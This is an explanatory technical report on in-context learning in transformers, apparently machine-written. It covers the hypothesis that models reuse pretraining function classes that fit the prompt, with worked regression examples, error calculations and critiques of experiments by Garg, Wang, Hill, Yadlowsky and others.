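# The low-test-error preference of in-context learning: why models tend to reuse pretraining functions that fit the prompt

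## What does it mean for a model to learn a function from its prompt?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new input without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model continues with "dog". But it may not have learned anything from those two pairs. It had already processed plenty of French and English during pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large body of data, so the pairs may only have pointed to an ability it already had. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that the better a function from pretraining fits the examples in the prompt, the more it counts in the model's answer. They called this the low-test-error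 preference.

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs 1 → 1, 2 → 4, 3 → 9, followed by the query 4. A person who recognises squares answers 16. A model pretrained only on straight lines through the origin, *y* = *wx*, with a different slope *w* each time, would answer differently if it could produce only lines. The least-squares slope for these three pairs is 36/14, or about 2.57, which gives an answer of about 10.3. A system that copies the output of the most similar example answers 9. All three answers depend on the prompt, so a model whose output changes with its examples has not necessarily learned the rule behind them.

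### The laboratory set-up

Nobody can list all the functions that appeared in a commercial language model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell which functions would be new to the model. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by generating all of the pretraining data themselves. Most experiments on the low-test-error preference use some version of their design.

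It works as follows. For each training sequence they drew a vector of 20 coefficients, *w*, at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They drew a series of inputs, each also a vector of 20 numbers, and computed the output *y* = *w*·*x* for each. Then they laid the numbers out in a row, input, output, input, output, and moved on to the next sequence with a fresh *w*. A small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models; this one had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters) started from random weights and learned to predict every output from the pairs before it and the input beside it. Training minimised the average squared error over all positions in the sequence:

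$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(M\big(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i,f(x_i),x_{i+1}\big)-f(x_{i+1})\Big)^2\right]$$

Here *M* is the model, *f* is the hidden function of that sequence, and the average is over random functions and random inputs. The training data contained no text. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 sequences each, which covered 32 million different functions. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the model on sequences with newly drawn functions.

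The functions of the form *w*·*x* make up a function class, a family with one function for each choice of *w*. On this class, the model did nearly as well as least squares, the best known method. Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 20 examples for the 20 unknown coefficients, least squares reaches zero error, while the transformer's error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.0006.

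Looking up the closest coefficient vector stored during training would not explain the network's low error. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best of 32 million stored vectors would still leave an error of around 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the best of which would leave an error of about 0.5, and it still came close to the original model's low error. In this set-up, at least, the claim that models "reuse" pretraining functions has to mean that the model has learned the form of the class and works out the coefficients from the prompt, not that it retrieves one remembered function.

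### Three ways a task can be new

The test functions of Garg and colleagues were new only in that the model hadn't been trained on their exact coefficients. It had been trained on millions of functions of the same form, with coefficients drawn from the same distribution. Discussions of ICL often confuse this kind of novelty with two others.

New coefficients within a known function class are the mildest case, though they can be closer to or further from those seen in training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions whose coefficient vectors all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction, then tested them on linear functions whose vectors lay outside that region. A new function class is a bigger step. For example, no line fits the pairs 1 → 1, 2 → 4, 3 → 9, so a model trained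 only on lines has seen no function that produces them. The inputs can also change while the function stays the same, for example when *x* comes from a range three times as wide as in training.

An input shift is a change in which inputs appear. A function shift is a change in the rule that links inputs to outputs, either because the coefficients fall outside the pretraining range or because the function has a different form. New coefficients drawn from the pretraining distribution count as neither. An out-of-distribution (OOD) task has an input shift, a function shift or both. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) calls these covariate shifts and task shifts, and adds query shifts, in which the query comes from a different distribution than the examples before it. In the simplified one-layer transformer analysed there, task shifts did little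 harm and covariate shifts did considerably more.

Garg and colleagues had already found a case of the same asymmetry. With 40 examples in the prompt, multiplying the coefficients by three raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.028, while multiplying the inputs by three raised it to 0.58. The outputs are identical in both cases, since 3*w*·*x* equals *w*·3*x*, so their size cannot explain the twentyfold gap. Function shifts can still hurt performance, though. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) tested models on noise-free polynomial data, where the examples completely determine the target function. Models that were nearly perfect on familiar prompts got sharply worse when either the functions or the inputs were shifted.

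### Learning a function or selecting one

There are two broad hypotheses about what happens inside the model. The first is that pretraining has given it a general procedure for finding whatever rule produced a set of pairs, so it can learn a function unlike any it has seen. Such a model would answer 16 in the example above, though it might need thirty pairs rather than three. The second is that the model selects among the functions it already has and tunes the choice to the prompt. If it had only lines to choose from, it would answer about 10.3, and more examples would only refine the slope.

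Garg and colleagues (2022) raised the same question about language models, asking whether the models learn new tasks or merely index into a vast set of known ones. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call these modes "task learning" and "task retrieval" and argue that one model can show both, depending largely on how many examples it gets. But even in task learning, in their account, the model can acquire an uncommon skill from the prompt only if pretraining gave that skill a nonzero probability.

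Success on linear functions with new coefficients cannot distinguish the hypotheses, because both a model that can learn any function and one that only fits lines would succeed. Distinguishing them requires tasks with a real function shift, so Wang and colleagues tested models on function classes that were absent from pretraining.

The low-test-error preference belongs to the second hypothesis. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue, with experiments and a theorem, that in-context learning tends to implement the pretraining function with low test error in the prompt. A function with lower error gains weight relative to one with higher error, but the model's prediction can still blend several functions. They also describe a related effect, in which pretraining functions gain weight when the inputs they were paired with in pretraining resemble the inputs in the prompt.

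The name is a little unfortunate. In machine learning "test error" normally means error on data that the learner has not seen. In the theorem it means the average squared error of a fixed function *f* on the *T* examples in the prompt, examples which the model has in front of it:

$$\text{prompt error}(f)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

The "test" in "test error" refers to the time when the prompt arrives, after pretraining. Wang and colleagues use the term both for a fixed function's error on the prompt's examples and for the whole model's error on the query, the input whose output it has to predict. This report calls the first "prompt error" and the second "query error". Prompt error can be computed from the prompt alone, but computing query error requires the right answer, which the model doesn't have.

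A function's prompt error can be much lower than its query error. Suppose pretraining left a model with just two functions, *y* = 2*x* and *y* = −*x*, and it receives the three pairs from the squares. The prompt error of 2*x* is (1 + 0 + 9)/3, or about 3.3, and that of −*x* is (4 + 36 + 144)/3, or about 61, so the preference correctly favours 2*x*. At the query 4, however, 2*x* gives 8 where the true answer is 16, a squared error of 64. Even the best-fitting line through the origin, with slope 2.57, has a prompt error of 1.8 and a query error of about 33. The function with the lowest prompt error is the best fit among those available, but how well it predicts the query depends on which functions the model learned in pretraining.

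### Three older accounts of in-context learning

The oldest of the accounts that bear on the preference treats ICL as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that a document has a hidden theme, or "concept", that makes its sentences hang together. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far. At test time it does the same with a prompt. From "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" it infers something like a series of short biographies, and so continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Formally, the prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

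$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

As examples accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero relative to the right one, provided the concepts are distinct enough, so the prompt in effect selects the right one. The proof assumes that the right concept is among those seen in pretraining. That assumption is false when a model pretrained on lines is shown squares, and Wang and colleagues criticize earlier Bayesian work for not specifying what the model infers in such a case. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to practical, large-scale language models.

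A different line of work asks what computation the network carries out. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of a simplified transformer can perform exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training, which nudges coefficients in the direction that reduces the error. Start with all coefficients at zero and take one step of size *η* on the squared error over *T* examples. The prediction for a query then becomes

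$$\hat{y}=\frac{\eta}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

This is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the query. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence, can compute this sum if its usual normalising step (the softmax) is left out. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on linear regression, its weights matched their construction after a simple rescaling. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers implement a faster, second-order method instead. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. In the linear case, both gradient descent and the second-order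 method tune the coefficients of a function whose form is already fixed, which fits the second hypothesis well.

In the simplest account, retrieval, the model finds the prompt examples most like the query and bases its answer on their outputs. *In-Context Learning* (2024) compares ICL to the *k*-nearest-neighbours method, which classifies an item by the labels of the most similar known items. *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (2023) uses "retrieval" in a different sense, in which the prompt calls up patterns from the model's memory. This is closer to Lin and Lee's "task retrieval". Retrieval from the prompt can't fully explain how models learn numerical functions. Garg and colleagues gave every example input the same pattern of plus and minus signs, and drew a query that almost always had a different pattern, so that no example was close to it. With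 40 examples, the model's error was 0.004, higher than the usual 0.0006 but far below that of nearest neighbours. Retrieval is more plausible for classification with made-up labels. If the prompt labels cheerful film reviews "foo" and gloomy ones "bar", a model that can already tell cheerful from gloomy needs only to find a similar review and copy its label.

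## What happens when a model trained on one kind of function is shown another?

To test unfamiliar function classes, Wang and colleagues trained three models from random weights, all with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The first trained only on linear functions. The second trained on quadratic functions, which square each of the 20 input numbers before taking the weighted sum, so that *y* = Σ *w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*². The third trained on two-layer ReLU networks, small neural networks that take several weighted sums of the inputs, replace negative sums with zero and take a weighted sum of the results. The researchers drew all inputs and coefficients from a standard Gaussian distribution.

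They then tested every model on all three classes, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The inputs had the same distribution throughout, so testing a model outside its own class changed only the class of function.

For each transformer, they also built a baseline with no pretraining. They took a model from the function class the transformer was trained on and fitted it to the prompt examples with 1,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001. The baseline for the linear-trained transformer is a single layer of coefficients, so it can only fit a linear function, even when the prompt comes from a quadratic one.

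Each transformer reached nearly zero error on the function class it was trained on, as Garg and colleagues had found for linear functions. On the other classes, its error approached the baseline's as the prompt grew. For example, when a transformer trained on linear functions was given a long prompt of examples from a quadratic function, its error was about the same as that of a linear fit to those examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that in-context learning stays within the pretraining function class and finds a near-optimal solution there.

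### How badly a linear function fits a quadratic one

The size of the error in the linear-to-quadratic case follows from a short calculation. Squaring removes the sign of an input, so *x<sub>j</sub>* and −*x<sub>j</sub>* give the same output. Any slope that helps on positive inputs hurts just as much on negative ones. With inputs centred on zero, the best linear function without an intercept therefore has all its coefficients at zero, and it predicts 0 for every query. Its expected squared error is

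$$\mathbb{E}[y^2]=\sum_{j=1}^{20}\mathbb{E}[w_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^4]=20\times 1\times 3=60$$

The cross terms vanish because the coefficients are independent and have mean zero. An intercept would reduce the error slightly, to 40, because it could fit the average output of each function.

On a quadratic prompt, a linear fit without an intercept cannot get its error below 60, however many examples it has. With a short prompt the error is above 60, because chance patterns in the sample produce slopes that don't hold for the query. More examples only push those slopes back towards zero, so a model confined to these linear functions can do no better than predict zero whatever the examples are.

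(The plots of Wang and colleagues must use some rescaling. Their definitions of the functions include none, but the vertical axes stop at 3.0, and at 1.25 in a later plot of linear-trained models on quadratic prompts. Dividing by the 20 dimensions, as Garg and colleagues did, would turn 60 into 3. Shrinking the quadratic outputs to the same variance as the linear ones would bring it down to 1.)

This calculation weakens part of the evidence. With a long quadratic prompt, the linear baseline predicts almost zero. A transformer that output zero for every unfamiliar prompt would have the same error, so close agreement here doesn't show that the transformer is fitting anything. The quadratic-trained model has the same problem on linear prompts, because no weighted sum of squares can track a function that changes sign when its input does.

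Prompts from ReLU networks make a better test. ReLU(*z*) equals *z*/2 + |*z*|/2, so it is half linear, and for the random networks in this experiment, the best linear function has half the squared error of always answering zero. To match the linear baseline here, the transformer has to infer a nonzero slope from the prompt, and Wang and colleagues report that the curves converge in all of their evaluation tasks. Giving linear prompts to the ReLU-trained model is a less clean test, because a two-layer ReLU network can represent any linear function exactly, using ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*, so these prompts aren't entirely new to the model.

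### The peak at twenty examples

Wang and colleagues treat another feature of the error curves as a fingerprint. When the linear-trained and quadratic-trained models faced a new class of functions, their error was higher at exactly 20 examples than on either side, a pattern statisticians call double descent.

This is easiest to see with one coefficient. Suppose the learner fits *y* = *wx* and the only example has input 0.1 and output 1. Only *w* = 10 fits exactly, and it predicts 20 at the query 2. If the true function isn't linear, that prediction may be far off. Now add a second example with input 1 and output 1. No slope fits both examples, so least squares gives a slope of about 1.09, and the prediction at 2 falls to about 2.2. The first prediction was so large because, with exactly as many examples as coefficients, the line had to fit the example perfectly, and the small input required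 a large slope.

With 20 coefficients the same thing happens in whichever direction the prompt's inputs vary least.

- With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. The standard least-squares solution takes the smallest of them, which keeps the predictions moderate.
- With exactly 20, only one vector fits. It has to reproduce every output, including whatever a linear function cannot explain, and it may need enormous coefficients to do so.
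- With more than 20, a perfect fit is usually impossible. The unexplained parts start to average out and the coefficients shrink again.

If the outputs are pure noise with variance *σ*², the expected query error of least squares with *T* examples is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{20}{T-21}\right)\qquad\text{for } T>21$$

This comes to 21*σ*² at 22 examples, about 2.1*σ*² at 40 and 1.25*σ*² at 100. Below the peak, ten examples also give about 2.1*σ*². From 19 to 21 examples the expected error is infinite, which shows up in an experiment as a tall spike. Quadratic outputs aren't independent noise, so the formula only indicates the shape of the curve for them. The formula also shows why the peak disappears on familiar prompts, because when the outputs are linear and noise-free, *σ*² is zero and the one vector that fits 20 examples is the right one.

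The quadratic-trained model should also peak at 20, because the functions in its training class have 20 coefficients and fitting them is ordinary linear regression with *x<sub>j</sub>*² in place of *x<sub>j</sub>*. The position of the peak matches the number of coefficients in the training class, which is better evidence than the existence of a peak alone. The peak also rules out the possibility that the transformer always outputs zero, since that would produce a flat curve.

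Wang and colleagues, however, overstate the case when they call double descent "unique to linear regression models", since deep neural networks can show it too. The peak suggests a procedure that fits 20 examples almost perfectly, which need not be the gradient descent used in their baseline. Gradient descent is slow in directions where the inputs vary little. If each step used the average squared error over the whole prompt, 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.001 would cover about 86% of the distance to the least-squares solution in a direction with variance 1, but only about 2% in a direction with variance 0.01. The low-variance directions cause the peak, so stopping this early would flatten most of it. At 20 examples, the transformer seems to behave more like exact least squares than like a briefly trained linear layer.

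### A proof for a one-layer model

For one very simplified transformer there is a proof that training on linear functions leads to linear predictions whatever the prompt contains. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analysed a single attention layer without the softmax. They trained it on prompts of *N* examples, with noise-free linear functions and Gaussian inputs whose covariance matrix Λ (the table of how much the inputs vary, and vary together) was the same in every prompt. Given a new prompt of *T* examples, the trained layer predicts

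$$\hat{y}=x_{\text{query}}^{\top}\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}y_i\,x_i\right),\qquad \Gamma=\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I$$

The sum in brackets comes from the prompt. Γ depends only on the training data, and the layer stores the inverse of Γ in its weights. When the training prompts are long, Γ is close to Λ.

Their theorem gives the layer's expected query error on a prompt from any function, linear or not:

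$$\mathbb{E}(\hat y-y)^2=\min_{w}\mathbb{E}(w\cdot x-y)^2+\frac{1}{T}\operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma\,\Gamma^{-2}\Lambda\right]+O\!\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\right)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the products *y·x*. The first term is the error of the best linear function. The next term shrinks as the test prompt gets longer. The last shrinks only if the *training* prompts were longer, so a layer trained on short prompts generally keeps some extra error no matter how many examples the test prompt contains.

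The result depends on a long list of assumptions:

- The model is one layer of linear attention, and its weights start from a particular kind of small initialisation.
- The training is idealised as gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an unlimited supply of prompts.
- The training functions are linear, with independent standard Gaussian coefficients.
- The test inputs, including the query, are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution as in training.
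- The outputs may follow any rule, and may be noisy, as long as certain averages are finite.

Wang and colleagues cite this theorem in support of their reading. The two agree for long prompts, but the quadratic example shows where they differ. With standard Gaussian inputs and very long training prompts, the formula gives an average error of 60 + 1440/*T*. The error falls from 132 at 20 examples to about 74 at 100 and approaches the 60 calculated above, with no peak at 20.

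Ordinary least squares inverts a matrix built from the prompt's inputs, and its error peaks when that matrix is nearly singular. The one-layer model instead uses a stored inverse, which suits the average training prompt and stays the same for every new one. The theorem therefore explains the error that the GPT-2 models approach but not the peak on the way there, which suggests that the deeper models do something the single layer can't.

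The stored inverse is also why Zhang and colleagues conclude that their layer does not run least squares, even where its predictions look similar. If all the inputs, including the query, are multiplied by *c* and the coefficients stay the same, least squares still finds the right answer, but the layer's prediction is too large by a factor of *c*². Tripling the inputs, for example, makes the prediction nine times too large. Training on prompts with varied covariances doesn't fix this. In one example, where the variance of each input followed an exponential distribution, the trained layer's average prediction was a third of the correct value.

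They also trained GPT-2 models on 20-dimensional linear functions, and these did better. A model trained with one fixed covariance still worked when the covariance varied from prompt to prompt, provided the variances weren't too large. Training on varied covariances extended that range, but the model still did worse than least squares at the largest scale tested, nine times the training variance. The errors also spiked whenever a test prompt was longer than the training prompts, possibly because training had never updated the parameters that mark those later positions, rather than because of double descent.

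### Evidence against least squares

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) posed a more direct challenge in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on linear functions of 20 variables, with 40 examples per prompt, but confined the inputs to a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. In two dimensions, this would be like drawing every training input from one line across a sheet of paper. They tested the model on inputs from the same subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace at right angles to it, and from the full space.

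Least squares works in all three cases, given enough examples. The transformer did well in the training subspace and badly in the perpendicular one. When Hill and colleagues mixed the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually as the unfamiliar part grew. They checked whether the model was running least squares on the familiar part and ignoring the rest, but its errors did not match that procedure either.

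The transformer also fell short on familiar prompts. It performed like least squares with fewer than 20 examples, but its error was several orders of magnitude higher once the examples outnumbered the coefficients. Hill and colleagues take this as proof that transformers do not emulate least squares even within their training distribution.

That last argument is weaker than the one from the subspaces. In the same comparison, ridge regression, a standard variant of least squares that penalises large coefficients, was also orders of magnitude worse, though it is clearly a regression algorithm. Limited numerical precision may explain part of the gap. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the squared error of transformers levelled off at about 10<sup>−5</sup>, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent, and that the networks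 had trouble learning even elementwise multiplication precisely. So a network could carry out the right steps and still lose accuracy at each one.

Rounding can't explain the failure outside the training subspace. Naim and colleagues found other failures under shifted functions and inputs, also in settings where classical estimators generalise exactly. However, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz found in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) that transformers approximated least squares and ridge regression better than a simpler type of network did, but only under mild shifts.

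### Does "implements the training class" survive?

The subspace experiment refutes the claim if "implements" means that the transformer contains a general procedure for fitting linear functions, which works on any inputs. It doesn't if the word means only that the model's errors approach those of the best function in its class for inputs like those in training. Wang and colleagues never changed the inputs in their single-class tests, so Hill and colleagues examined a case that the original evidence didn't cover.

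In a variant of the subspace experiment that is more relevant to the claim, Hill and colleagues restricted the *coefficients* to 10 dimensions in training while the inputs ranged over all 20, and found very similar results. Functions with coefficients perpendicular to those used in training are still linear, so the transformer should have handled them if "the training class" meant all linear functions.

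A narrower definition of the class fits better, one that includes only the linear functions whose coefficients lie in the training subspace. None of these can predict the outputs of a function with perpendicular coefficients, because those outputs are unrelated to any input direction they use. The best available answer is again zero, so we would expect the model to fail. On this reading, the result supports the idea that models reuse pretraining functions, and it shows that the set they reuse can be much smaller than the label "linear" suggests, since training covered only particular linear functions on particular inputs. Training on even a million linear functions did not help with quadratic prompts, which is relevant to the later discussion of task diversity.

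Under the input restriction, the perpendicular parts of the training inputs were always zero, so training did not favor any particular way of handling them. The idea that models reuse pretraining functions does not predict what happens when those parts are nonzero, so the model's poor performance there is not evidence for or against it.

### What matching error curves can show

Both sides of this dispute rely mainly on error curves. If two procedures have clearly different errors on the same prompts, they are different procedures, but equal errors are much weaker evidence that they are the same. For example, when the right answer is 16, predictions of 10 and 22 both have a squared error of 36. Averaging over thousands of prompts hides such disagreements further. The match that Wang and colleagues report is therefore evidence of how well the transformer predicts, but only indirect evidence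 of how it makes its predictions.

A stronger test compares predictions prompt by prompt. von Oswald and colleagues measured the distance between the predictions of their single linear-attention layer and those of one gradient-descent step, and checked that both changed in the same direction when the query changed. They also blended the trained weights with their hand-built ones and found that the error stayed the same, including on inputs unlike the training data. Wang and colleagues could make the same comparison of predictions with their GPT-2 models. It would help most in the linear-to-quadratic case, where an idle model and a fitted line have the same error.

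Hill and colleagues looked inside the network, at the last internal representation before the output, and found that prompts from the training distribution varied mainly along the same two directions. From this pattern, they defined a statistical region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. For the model trained on the restricted inputs, about 94% of familiar prompts fell inside it, against 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a model trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%. Fitting the pattern was also strongly linked to low error. The pattern can be used to flag a prompt on which the model is likely to fail, even when no one knows the right answer, but it does not identify the algorithm the model uses.

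What a network computes may also depend on its training target. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a linear-attention model trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty on large weights, learned to use the exact formula, though only for a simple regression task. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points out that training may not find an algorithm even when the architecture can express it. It also remains unclear whether findings from simplified models like the linear-attention one carry over to standard transformers.

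## What changes when pretraining covers several kinds of function?

A model pretrained on one function class can only use that class, even when a prompt doesn't fit it, but a model pretrained on several can select among them. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) studied this selection in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They used the same set-up and transformer size as Garg and colleagues, and trained the model on about a billion sequences. For each sequence, they picked one of two function classes at random, then drew a function from it. The prompt didn't name the class, so the model had to infer it from the examples.

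They built their mixtures from four classes:

- dense linear functions, in which all 20 coefficients are nonzero
- sparse linear functions, in which most of the 20 coefficients are zero (in training, all but two)
- two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units
- waves of the form *β* cos(2π*ωx*), which take a single number as input and have a random height *β* and frequency *ω*

### Dense or sparse?

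In the main experiment, half of the training functions were dense and half were sparse, and the test prompts contained 16 examples. Sixteen examples can't determine 20 unknown coefficients, so some error on dense functions is unavoidable. The best estimate for dense functions is the smallest coefficient vector that fits the examples. On average it misses 4/20 of the true vector's squared length, so its error is 0.2 on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The same estimate has an error of 0.2 on sparse functions, because the inputs have no preferred direction. A method that assumes only two coefficients matter can get close to zero error on sparse functions, so a model that treats every prompt as dense has much more error on them than necessary.

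On dense prompts, the mixed model did about as well as a model trained only on dense functions, and on sparse prompts it did about as well as one trained only on sparse functions. Each single-class model did poorly on the other class's prompts. The mixed model also did about as well as single-class models with other mixing proportions, as long as neither class was too rare, and with mixtures of dense linear functions and ReLU networks. The small gaps between the mixed and single-class models closed quickly as the prompt grew.

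*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports the same pattern. A transformer trained on both classes came close to least squares on dense prompts and to the Lasso on sparse ones. The Lasso is a variant of least squares that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero.

Selection also depended on model size. Yadlowsky and colleagues compared models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters. On dense prompts, the 1.2-million-parameter model matched the largest, but on sparse prompts both smaller models were clearly worse.

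Prompt error alone cannot explain the result on sparse prompts. With 16 examples and 20 free coefficients, some dense function always fits the prompt perfectly, as does the true sparse function. If the model compared the classes only by the prompt error of their best-fitting members, dense and sparse would tie. But its predictions were nearly identical to those of the sparse-only model.

The tie breaks in favour of the sparse class because few prompts fit a sparse function, so by Bayes' rule a prompt that does is strong evidence for that class. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested for this preference using Markov chains (random sequences in which the next symbol depends on the last few) and linear regression. Although the more complex class in their tasks could represent anything the simpler one produced, their transformers consistently favoured the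 simplest class that was sufficient to explain the prompt.

### Functions between the two classes

Yadlowsky and colleagues also varied the number of nonzero coefficients in the test function. For very sparse and very dense functions, the mixed model's predictions were almost the same as those of the matching single-class model. At about 3 to 7 nonzero coefficients, its predictions differed from those of both single-class models, and Yadlowsky and colleagues describe them as something in between.

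The difference score for two models is the average squared difference between their predictions, divided by the average squared difference between the predictions of the dense-only and sparse-only models. A model that always predicted the midpoint of those two models' predictions would score 0.25 against each. Scores above 0.25 against both would mean that a model was doing something other than averaging.

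The blending is surprising because the reported results come from training data without noise, so a function is ruled out if it fails to match even one example. If the true function has four nonzero coefficients, 16 examples rule out every function with only two. The ideal predictor for this mixture would therefore drop the sparse class and make the same predictions as the dense-only model.

The trained network didn't do this. It seems to have left some weight on sparse functions that fit only roughly, which is closer to the graded preference Wang and colleagues describe than to strict elimination. But a network of this size may just be imprecise about when to switch.

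### Functions outside the mixture

Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on an equal mixture of lines and waves, both with a single input, and it predicted well on prompts from either class. They then tested it on weighted sums of a line and a wave, which it should also be able to handle if it could blend its classes in general. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but erratic and unjustified by the examples when both contributed substantially.

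None of the models predicted such a sum well, although the one trained only on lines came close to the line of best fit. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that the model can blend sparse and dense functions without having a general ability to combine what it has learned.

They also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies came from a gamma distribution with an average of 1. They estimated that about 100 of the billion training functions had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5, though the distribution implies closer to 20, nearly all of them above 5. The models generalised well to frequencies that were merely uncommon, but broke down on those so rare that training had hardly included any. Sharing a formula with the pretraining functions was therefore not enough. This agrees with the subspace experiments of Hill and colleagues, in which models failed on functions of a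 familiar form because training had not covered the region those functions came from.

### Selection by error or a default class?

Wang and colleagues asked whether a mixed model also selects well when the test function belongs to none of its classes. They trained a GPT-2 model on linear functions, quadratic functions and ReLU networks together, and compared it with models trained on each class alone. The test functions were of four kinds:

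- weighted sums of square roots, Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*√*x<sub>j</sub>*
- weighted sums of cubes, Σ *w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*³
- a linear function plus a quadratic one, with separate coefficients
- two-layer networks that use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of ReLU

(They can't have run the square-root test exactly as written, since half of all Gaussian inputs are negative and have no real square root.)

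The mixed model's error on each kind of function was comparable to that of the best single-class model. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that ICL automatically selects the best pretraining functions for the prompt.

However, the ReLU-trained model was the best single-class model on all four kinds of test function, as Wang and colleagues note. A mixed model that compared the three classes by their error on the prompt would therefore match it on all four. So would a mixed model that treated every prompt as coming from a ReLU network unless a linear or quadratic function fitted exactly. The experiment cannot distinguish these two mixed models, even though only the first compares how badly the classes fit.

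ReLU networks probably did best partly because they are the most flexible of the three classes and can approximate curves that linear and quadratic functions can't. Training may also have made the ReLU-trained model less likely to fit the examples exactly, because twenty examples are never enough to determine a ReLU network. The other two models seem to fit them exactly at their error peak.

The results on sparse prompts are some evidence that models don't generally default to the most flexible class. Dense linear functions include all the sparse ones, yet Yadlowsky and colleagues' mixed model still behaved like the sparse-only model when the prompt was sparse. Deora and colleagues found the same preference for the simpler class. But in both cases the simpler class fitted the examples exactly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, neither simple class fits them exactly, so the model may behave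 differently.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to leave out the ReLU networks. Suppose a model trains only on linear and quadratic functions, and then receives two of the test functions that Wang and colleagues already used. With standard Gaussian inputs, the best function in each class would leave these shares of the mean squared output unexplained:

| Test function | Best linear function | Best quadratic function |
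|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 40% | 100% |
| Linear plus quadratic | 75% | 25% |

The cubic row follows from the moments of a Gaussian. The best linear approximation to *x*³ is 3*x*, which leaves a mean squared error of 6, compared with a mean squared output of 15. A quadratic function explains none of *x*³, for the same reason it explains none of a linear function. In the linear-plus-quadratic case, each input contributes 1 to the mean squared output through the linear part, which the linear class captures, and 3 through the quadratic part, which the quadratic class captures.

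The better class therefore differs between the two test functions. A model that selects by error should match the predictions of the linear-trained model on cubic prompts and the quadratic-trained model on the other prompts, while a model with a fixed default should match the same one on both. The prompts should contain around 100 examples, well past the peak at 20.

A second experiment could keep the ReLU networks but test on linear functions with a slight bend. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the error of a ReLU-trained model on linear prompts falls as the prompt gets longer, probably because the model needs many examples to approximate a linear function. With about 40 examples, the linear-trained model should do better than the ReLU-trained model on a nearly linear function. A mixed model that selected by error would then make predictions like the linear-trained model's, while one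 that defaulted to ReLU networks wouldn't. In both experiments, the researchers should compare the models' predictions on each prompt as well as their average errors.

### How a transformer could select

In Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, there is an explicit construction of a transformer that selects by error. The procedure is one that statisticians use all the time:

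1. Split the prompt examples into a training part and a validation part.
2. Run several base algorithms on the training part, for example ridge regression with different penalties.
3. Measure the error of each resulting function on the validation part.
4. Predict with the function that has the lowest validation error, or with an average of those that come close to it.

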